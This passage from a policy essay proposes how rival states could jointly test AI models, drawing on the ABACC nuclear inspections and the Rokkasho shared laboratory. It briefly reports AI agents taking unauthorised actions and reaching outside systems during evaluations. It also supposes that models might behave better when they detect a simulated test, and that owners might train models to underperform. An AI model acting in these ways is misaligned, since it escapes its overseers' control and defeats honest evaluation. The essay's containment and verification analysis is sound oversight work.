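An AI specialist is also better than a layperson at noticing a rigged test. But the same skill would help her recognise the most valuable file, or spot an idea in the code that her own country's developers had missed. She could carry that idea home in her head, and neither an upload limit nor a search would stop her. The two states can reduce this risk by having specialists write and review the tests before the model arrives, and by keeping those specialists away from the machine while it holds the decrypted weights. Keeping them away would lose some of the benefit of having an expert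 in the room, and it is the opposite of ABACC's practice of choosing inspectors who know each plant's technology.

### Company property and continuing rivalry

The most sensitive plants that ABACC inspects belong largely to public bodies. INB owns the plant at Resende, Brazil's navy runs the one at Iperó, and CNEA developed Pilcaniyeu. When Argentina and Brazil agreed to open them to inspection, each government was mostly deciding what to do with its own property.

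Companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that promised access to one would first have to persuade or compel its owner. The owner might worry as much about a domestic competitor as about a foreign state, and would lose time and computing power to the tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so a method that looks feasible there could still fail because a company's lawyers refuse to let inspectors in.

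The IAEA can inspect privately owned nuclear power stations in countries such as Japan because national law obliges the owners to cooperate. Two AI rivals could pass similar laws before opening a test site. Krawec's inventory reports would come from AI developers or data centre operators, and Krawec expects them to be more willing to report if the inspectorate keeps the reports confidential.

Company ownership also makes it harder for the other state to see the tests as neutral. Dong argues that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around US companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside verification. A jointly owned site would partly address both complaints, since neither side would have to accept tests that the other had designed alone.

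The difference in stakes is harder to overcome. Argentina and Brazil have both promised not to have nuclear weapons, and neither learns much of military value from the other's uranium accounts. The United States and China have made no such promise about advanced AI. Each wants the best models and would learn from a thorough test how far ahead or behind its rival was. That gives the owner a reason to hide what a model can do and the tester a reason to steal the model.

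A computer running an AI model would need stronger protection than ABACC's seals provide. Those seals help reassure two governments that had already decided against the bomb, whereas the locks at an AI test site would have to withstand a government that badly wanted what was inside. Harack and colleagues (2025) say that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand serious attacks by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

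Dong would object that rivals can begin verification while they are still competing. In his view, the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards gets the order wrong. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections while they still distrusted each other. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Years before the two countries signed it, engineers began developing the equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied.

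Cold War missile inspections are good evidence that verification is possible despite continuing rivalry, and on this point they are a better precedent than ABACC. But American inspectors only had to identify Soviet missiles, whereas evaluating a rival's AI model means running it on a jointly controlled machine. The inspections therefore offer little evidence that a rival would accept that much exposure.

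### When the guarded object can act

Nuclear material has to be protected from people, but a computer running an AI model also has to be secured so that the model cannot reach outside systems. Models under test did reach outside systems in 2026, according to their developers, and Dong reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations.

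Seals and cameras are poorly suited to this danger. They record people opening doors and moving equipment, but a program can send a command or alter a file without breaking a seal. The site would need to keep its logs on a separate device, where the tested machine could add entries but not change existing ones.

An upload limit would not help much either. It works against the theft of weights because they are so large, but the instructions for a cyberattack may take up only a few kilobytes. The safest arrangement is an air gap, meaning that the test computer has no connection to the outside.

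Some of the most important tests concern what a model does when it can browse the internet and use other software. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't by itself verify computations that involve such outside tools, because the model could use them to send data out or bring data in. The testers could simulate the internet inside the site, but a capable model might notice the simulation and behave better than it would on the real internet. The two states would have to choose between a more realistic test and a safer one, and ABACC offers no guidance because its inspectors have never faced this choice.

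### Whether better enclosures could close the gap

Supporters of AI verification have a reasonable answer to several of these problems. They would put the computers inside an enclosure that detects any attempt to open it, and let engineers from both states check everything inside before the first test. Harack and colleagues describe enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. A middle option is to enclose a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, such as NVIDIA's 72-chip rack.

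Ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors could watch the pod without recording its calculations. The equipment inside could also answer a coded signal every few seconds, using a secret key the designers had stored in it. If the answers stopped, the other state would know something had happened. The sensors need careful design, because measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal the data it is processing. Averages over longer periods don't pose the same risk.

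A stronger enclosure would react to an intruder as well as raise an alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions a design that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. An enclosure could instead erase only the model's weights. Weights are easy to copy, which is a problem for the accounts, but it also means the owner can keep the original at home. After a false alarm, the owner could reload the weights in about 13 minutes over the fast connection in the earlier example. The designers could therefore make the sensors very sensitive, which would be unacceptable at a uranium store if every false alarm destroyed the material.

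Repairs would be a recurring weakness, because AI chips often develop faults and each replacement means opening the enclosure. If 5% of chips failed in a year, a 72-chip machine would need a repair about every three months, and inspectors from both states could attend each one. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need a repair almost every week. This is a good reason to keep the site small, or to leave a broken chip switched off until the next planned visit.

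The chips are also the hardest part to check. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so inspectors learn little about one chip by taking another apart.

Destroying a sample of chips to inspect them is useful against an attack that needs many altered chips, but not if a single one can give a spy access to the whole machine. Suppose two states buy 1,000 chips and take 50 of them apart, and can recognise an altered chip when they see it. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is more than 99% if 100 of the 1,000 have been altered, but 5% if only one has.

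Engineers could avoid relying on the advanced chips by surrounding them with simpler devices that control everything going in or out, and that both states can inspect. Inspectors can photograph the circuits of older, single-layer chips, which have much larger parts. Harack and colleagues expect such hardware to be slower, which would be a serious drawback for a commercial data centre but matters less at a test site. A limit of one gigabyte a day is about 93,000 bits a second, which a home internet connection could handle in the 1990s. Couriers could bring in the model's encrypted weights on a drive and deliver the key separately.

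Alternatively, each state could install its own device to calculate a coded record of the same traffic. Any difference between the two records would expose a fault or a fraud. Harack and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future research and suggest that a third party could add another device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the similar problem of checking all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without any processor that both sides have to trust. Even with a complete record of the traffic, the states would still have to work out what it meant.

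Checking the software is easier, because engineers from both countries can read the same code before it runs. Harack and colleagues suggest developing it jointly or in public, with cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. The owner would still have to allow some secret content, since the tester can't reveal its questions. But the agreed program could limit what those questions can do, for example by allowing only a score to leave the enclosure.

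These ideas answer only some of the objections. A self-erasing enclosure with a strict upload limit would make it much harder to copy the weights, and an agreed program could keep both the model and the questions secret. Neither would make the two states less competitive, require a company to hand over its model, or solve the problem of testing a model that needs the internet.

The technical methods for verifying how AI hardware is used are unfinished. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. It expected most of the other methods it reviewed to need years of research. In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed tamper-proof server enclosures and small, jointly secured clusters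 as open problems. It concluded that, without substantial progress, states could probably get round checks built into chips or attached to them. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were closer to ready because they need no new technology.

Little had changed by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for auditing AI, whose top level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They know of no existing system that lets a state keep its computations secret while proving exactly what they were, but they think existing hardware could come close.

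A trial could help settle this disagreement without putting a real model at risk. The two states could fill an enclosure with 1,000 gigabytes of random numbers, which would be as hard to smuggle out as real weights but worthless to a thief. Each side's best attackers could then spend a year trying to steal the file. If either team succeeded, the states would have lost only the cost of the hardware. If both failed, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a government might save its best method for a real model.

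## Running evaluation hardware jointly: a worked design

Two rival states could share a computer for testing AI models in three ways. One state could host and run it while the other inspects, a joint agency could hold and run it, or they could hand it to a third party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centres among the projects governments would have to start early, but no published source appears to describe how a two-state agency would run one from day to day. The design below is therefore inferred from ABACC's practice, a shared nuclear laboratory in Japan and the proposals for secure data centres. Its numbers are assumptions except where a source supplies them.

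### Who could steal, rig or stop a test

In each arrangement, one state owns the model and the other sets the questions.

| Arrangement | Who could steal | Who could rig the result | Who could stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner hosts and runs the computer, and the tester inspects | The owner could copy the questions, but the tester would find it hard to copy the weights | The owner, by loading a weaker model or altering the output | The owner, at any time |
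| An agency of both states holds and runs the computer | Staff from either state who deceived or recruited their counterparts, or the host state by force | Either state, with altered chips or a biased test | Either state, by withdrawing its staff |
| A third party holds and runs the computer | The third party's staff, or a state that recruited them | The third party, or a state with influence over it | The third party, by closing the site, or either rival, by withholding its files |

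ABACC's system is closest to the arrangement in which the owner hosts, since Brazil runs the plant at Resende and Argentines check it. This is probably the cheapest option, because the weights stay with the owner and inspectors need to be there only around the time of a test. But the owner has chosen the computer, built the room and supplied the power. The tester's inspectors could seal the machine and check its files, but they would have to look for hidden equipment in a building the owner had had years to prepare. They would also have to bring secret test questions into that building. If the tester hosted instead, it could trust the result more easily, but the owner would have to send its weights to a rival.

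Hosting by the owner may still be good enough for modest purposes, such as checking a published safety claim with public questions, because the tester would have no secrets to expose.

If a third party ran the hardware, both rivals would have to worry about it as well as each other. Its staff would need to understand advanced AI hardware, and a country with enough such people may have AI companies of its own. A spy who recruited a staff member would not have to get past anyone from the state whose secrets he was stealing. The IAEA can act as a third party for uranium partly because its inspectors learn little that they could use at home. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would reduce the risk of theft by letting both rivals monitor the site, which makes it more like a joint agency.

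In a joint agency, a staff member trying to steal the other state's secrets has to get past a colleague from that state. However, either state can end a test by calling its staff home. This disadvantage seems acceptable because an interrupted test causes a delay and the owner can reload the weights, whereas nobody can undo a theft. A joint agency is therefore probably the best of the three when both the model and the questions are secret.

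### The shared laboratory at Rokkasho

ABACC and the IAEA already share cameras, measuring instruments and audit software. A nuclear laboratory in northern Japan is a closer precedent for a joint test site, because two organisations run all of it together. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built the Rokkasho plant there to reprocess 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010) reports that a much smaller German plant recovered about 300 kg of plutonium from 30 tonnes. At the same rate, Rokkasho would produce about 8,000 kg a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant need results too quickly to send samples to the IAEA's own laboratories in Austria.

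The IAEA and Japan have therefore run a laboratory together at the plant since 2005. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) places it inside one of the plant's buildings, and IAEA (2012) describes it as a joint facility. It is unclear who legally owns the laboratory. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) does Japan's share of the work for the government.

NMCC and IAEA staff share the analysis rooms and tested the instruments together before accepting them. The samples include dissolved used fuel and plutonium solution. NMCC says the two organisations analyse the samples independently so that each can draw its own conclusions.

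JNFL's equipment draws the samples from the plant's tanks, so inspectors have to be sure that nobody tampers with the samples on the way to the laboratory. The IAEA developed and installed a system that checks the vials both empty and full, tracks each one from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back, and confirms that the sample came from the right tank. This gives the IAEA its own evidence of what the sampling machinery did, even though JNFL runs it.

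The order in which people see the data also matters. Johnson and Ehinger explain that neither JNFL nor the Japanese government should normally receive the IAEA's measurements until JNFL has declared its own figures. A dishonest operator that saw the measurements first could adjust its declaration to match.

Equipment sharing at Rokkasho as a whole worked less well. The plant has more than 50 measurement or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. To save money and space, the inspectorates agreed to share many of these, sometimes with the operator as well. Most of the shared systems were originally designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that separately owned systems may be better where possible, and that outside experts should try to break into every system, shared or not.

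They are more positive about the laboratory. It shortens the journey during which someone could tamper with a sample, and they rate its results as equal in quality to those from the IAEA's main laboratory in Austria. The laboratory probably does better because inspectors control it, whereas many of the other systems had to fit into a plant designed for someone else's purposes.

A shared laboratory also creates a problem when it is out of service. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai's *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2023) rules out sending the laboratory's many samples elsewhere. JNFL, where all three work, decided to help move the analysis to its own laboratory if necessary. The inspectors would then have to authenticate samples and procedures in a laboratory owned by the company they are checking. An AI test site could avoid this by keeping a second machine that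 both states had already approved.

Rokkasho is a good precedent for organising shared work, but a weaker one for sharing secrets between rivals. Japan and the IAEA do not compete to build reprocessing plants, and a chemist can't reproduce the plant from measuring a drop of plutonium solution.

### Designing the agency

An agency for AI tests could copy ABACC's structure of a board above a small permanent staff. It would need a rule for breaking ties, which ABACC's treaty lacks, because the states couldn't wait for diplomats to settle a dispute over a computer holding a rival's model.

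The founding treaty could keep two board members from each state but specify what happens after each kind of tie. If the board split over whether a test should continue, the test would stop. If it split over whether to accept a new machine, the agency would reject it. If it split over a result, each state would keep its copy of the records and the agency would announce that there was no agreed result. A state could obstruct the agency by forcing ties, but it couldn't gain access to anything that way.

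Four pairs of managers would run the site. One pair would direct the agency, a second would manage security, a third the machines, and a fourth the tests and their records. The two directors could exchange posts every year, as ABACC's do, and a named deputy would cover any post that a government left empty.

Each government would lend technicians and guards full-time, perhaps for two years. ABACC can call inspectors away from their ordinary jobs because a visit lasts only days, but someone has to be with the AI hardware all the time. It would be safer to borrow technicians from public laboratories than from AI companies with competing models. People who repaired the machines would not write the tests.

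ABACC's immunities protect people and their papers, and an AI test site would need similar protection for its hardware. The host state would promise that its police, courts and customs officers would not enter the site, search or seize the computers, or order the agency to hand over data. The protection should cover equipment on its way to the site, and should continue after the treaty ends until both states have confirmed that the machines hold no data. It should also block private claims, because a company suing the agency over a patent might otherwise ask a court to seize a computer that still held someone else's model.

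The agency would keep two identical logs, one for each state, and the officers on duty would sign every entry in both. Each state could also record the machine's permitted output through its own device. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes a study of a similar method, in which inspectors would receive an authenticated copy of the signal from the operator's instruments. Some documents would be too sensitive to copy. Johnson and Ehinger recommend storing secret plant designs on site under the seals of both the IAEA and the state, and two AI rivals could store their technical files the same way.

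An outside observer would help third countries believe the results. The observer could come from an international organisation or from a state that both rivals accepted. She would serve a fixed term that neither rival could shorten alone, and would attend the main steps of every test without seeing the weights or the questions. She could report a breach of procedure without the board's permission, and hire outside specialists to test the equipment's security by attacking it.

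The site should be in a third country that depends on neither rival for its defence. Nobody should enter the machine room or open an enclosure alone. Starting or restarting a test should require one officer from each state, but either officer alone could stop it. The agency should pick its machines and spare parts at random from a large commercial stock, so that neither state could know in advance which chips to alter. When a machine is no longer needed, staff from both states should watch its chips and storage devices being shredded.

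### One test, from delivery to result

Suppose the two states want to know whether a model can complete at least half of a certain kind of hacking task without human help. The tester writes 200 such tasks. Before anything reaches the site, both sides approve the program that will run them and agree on the format of the result.

The owner gives the observer a hash of the weights, and the tester gives her a hash of its encrypted questions. Neither can then change its file unnoticed. The owner also submits a sealed estimate of the score, much as JNFL declares its figures before it sees the IAEA's. If the estimate and the score are far apart, both sides have a reason to look for a fault. The estimate would not expose an owner that had deliberately trained the model to do badly, because that owner would predict a low score.

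The machine arrives in a crate that both states sealed at the supplier's warehouse. Technicians from each side count its parts and compare them with the approved design. They can't examine everything equally closely. The IAEA had the same problem at Rokkasho, where almost 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards needed calibration. Inspectors fully checked three calibration runs for the most important tanks and witnessed at least one for others, but relied on the operator's data for the least important. At an AI site, both teams should check every device that controls what data can enter or leave, but could check only a random sample of cooling fans.

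Next, the technicians run a public model on the machine. Each state runs the same model on a computer at home, and the answers should match except for small differences, which may arise because machines round numbers differently. The technicians then recheck a few randomly chosen parts just before they close the enclosure, as IAEA inspectors did before JNFL permanently closed the shielded cells at Rokkasho. Both states and the observer put their seals on the enclosure.

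Couriers bring the encrypted weights and the encrypted questions. The machine calculates their hashes, and the observer compares these with the ones she already holds. A rehearsal with dummy questions confirms that nothing except the agreed result comes out. The two governments send their keys only after both checks, in a form that only the sealed machine can read. Until the keys arrive, neither side's secrets are readable at the site.

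The test runs for two weeks against a simulated computer network inside the enclosure. Two officers, one from each state, watch the seals, the temperature and a count of finished tasks, but do not see the questions or answers. If either officer stops the test, each writes down why before they discuss it.

The 200 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the tester might have written, so a score near one half would be uncertain. Its standard error would be

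√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035

or about 7 tasks. The two states could agree beforehand to allow two standard errors on either side. A score of 115 or more would then count as above the threshold, and 85 or fewer as below it. Anything in between would lead to another 200 tasks, which would reduce the standard error of the combined score from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

Suppose the model completes 131 tasks. The machine produces a signed message containing only the word "above", because the exact number would reveal more than the tester needs to know. Before anyone opens the message, the managers compare their logs and decide whether the test followed the agreed procedure. If they saw the result first, a manager who disliked it could go looking for a fault. Once both have signed, the observer opens the message in front of representatives of the two governments, who decide together whether to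 publish it.

The machine still holds the model's answers, which may include working cyberattacks. Erasing them at once would be safest, but they are the best evidence if someone disputes the result. The agency could keep them in the enclosure for 30 days, encrypted so that opening them would take both states' keys. The machine would erase the weights as soon as both states accepted the result, and everything else after 30 days.

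The result would apply only to the file that the owner submitted, and not to any other model the owner might be using.

### How many people it would take

The smallest possible guard is one officer from each state, working three shifts a day:

2 officers × 3 shifts × 365 days = 2,190 person-shifts a year

2,190 ÷ 220 shifts per person = about 10 people

ABACC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) gives 889 inspector-days for that year, including work before and after each inspection. Guarding one AI site would therefore take about 2.5 times the staff time ABACC spent on all the nuclear facilities in both countries. Dunlap counted 77 of these facilities, and ABACC counted 75.

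ABACC's workload has since grown, so the gap is now smaller. ABACC reports 1,222 days of availability for 2024, the latest year with a comparable figure, although its separate figures for the two countries add up to 1,212. The AI site would take about 1.8 times as many days on either total.

ABACC's experience shows how quickly continuous presence uses up staff time. The agency attributes a 60% rise in inspection effort in 2024 to the six-month transfer of used fuel at Angra 2. The increase was about 200 inspector-days, or slightly more than one per day of the transfer. Keeping two officers on duty around the clock for the same period would have taken about 1,100 inspector-days.

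A roster of ten would also be fragile. Each state's five officers could work 1,100 shifts and would need to cover 1,095, so a single case of flu could leave a gap. With six officers, each state would have 225 spare shifts for illness, training and handovers. The agency might need more cover in an emergency. In 2020 ABACC restricted work at its headquarters to essential tasks and let its staff log in from home, which guards could not do.

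Keeping another pair of people at the entrance around the clock would take twelve more staff. With perhaps six technicians to repair the machines and the eight managers, the total would be 38, compared with 23 permanent staff at ABACC.

NMCC's budget is a useful check on the cost. NMCC's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff, including 40 chemical analysts in two laboratories, and an annual budget of $30 million, or about $190,000 per employee. At the same rate, the AI agency would cost about $7 million a year before buying any AI chips. This is more than ABACC's whole budget but a small amount for two governments with advanced AI industries.

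### How the arrangement could fail

A walkout would probably begin quietly. One government might send replacements late, leave a manager's post empty or call several officers home for "consultations". It might also fall behind with its payments or suddenly ask for copies of all its records. The machine should pause if either state no longer has an officer on duty, and erase the weights if the officer has not returned within, say, 12 hours. The treaty can't stop a state from walking out to avoid a bad result, but it could require the observer to report who left and at what stage of the test.

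Signs that the host state planned to seize the machines might include unexplained power cuts, new customs demands or a court case challenging the site's immunity. Soldiers around the building would be a late sign, leaving staff no time to remove the computers. Staff could still make the stored weights useless by deleting the short key that decrypts them, but this would not erase the working copy in the computer's memory. Memory chips can hold data for seconds after losing power, or longer if cooled, so the machine should overwrite its memory before it shuts down.

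Recruitment of staff is harder to notice. Signs might include a guard repeatedly asking to work with the same partner, taking an interest in equipment outside her job or having money she can't explain. The agency could draw the pairs at random and announce them just before each shift. But if a spy had recruited one of the six officers from each state, those two would still be on duty together in about one shift in 36, or 30 times a year. The enclosure's alarms should therefore go directly to both governments and the observer as well as to the officers on duty. The observer could also interview staff in private, since a guard is better placed than any camera to notice that a colleague has changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective.

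Accidental faults could do as much damage as spying if each side blamed the other for them. If 5% of chips fail each year, chip failures would interrupt about 13% of two-week tests on a machine with 72 chips. A fault would be more suspicious if the two logs differed, or if faults kept happening when the same officer was on duty. After any serious fault, the agency should leave the machine sealed and repeat the test on its spare. If the results agree, the states can take their time examining the broken machine.

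A state that intended to contest a result might start complaining about the questions late in the test, or refuse to sign off a procedure it had already approved. Objections about the machine are fairly easy to settle by running the test again, but objections about what the tasks measure are much harder, because an owner could argue that success in a simulated network is little evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. The two states could send such disputes to a panel with an independent chairman, like the tribunal in the Quadripartite Agreement. But if the specialists disagree about what the test means, the panel may only be able to report that they disagree. It would be better for the states to discover this while testing a model with little at stake.

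### A trial with a harmless model

The two states could rehearse the whole procedure for six months with a public model that anyone can download. Apart from safety, the main advantage of a public model is that both governments could run the same tests at home and check whether the joint site produced the same scores, which they could not do with a secret model.

They could still make theft worth attempting. The observer could randomly change a few thousand of the model's parameters and offer a reward to anyone on either side who could report the changes. This would be more realistic than guarding a file of random numbers, because the machine would have to decrypt and use the model while the attackers were at work.

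The observer could also hide 20 problems for the staff to find, such as a broken seal, an extra storage device or a file with one altered parameter. Finding all 20 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because staff who miss one problem in seven on average would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

The trial would count as a success if it met conditions that the two states had set before it began:

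- Scores from the joint site agreed with those from both home computers, within the expected error.
- Nobody reported the secret changes to the model.
- Staff found all 20 hidden problems and raised no more than one false alarm a month.
- In an unannounced rehearsal of a walkout and another of a seizure, the machine erased the model in time.
- The agency settled at least one staged dispute over a result within 30 days.

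If the attackers obtained the secret changes even once, the states should not bring in a valuable model until they had found out how and repeated the trial. A few missed seals would be less serious, since better training might fix the problem.

Argentina and Brazil might be good candidates to try the procedure first. In *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, Luers suggests that ABACC could be a testing ground for new technologies, including AI, because the two countries already trust each other. She means tools for nuclear verification, but the same trust would make it easier to fix a bad roster or an unclear rule without a diplomatic quarrel. It would also make the trial less demanding, because Argentine and Brazilian officers would probably accept explanations for a fault that American and Chinese officers would not. The United States and China would therefore have to repeat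 the trial with their own staff.
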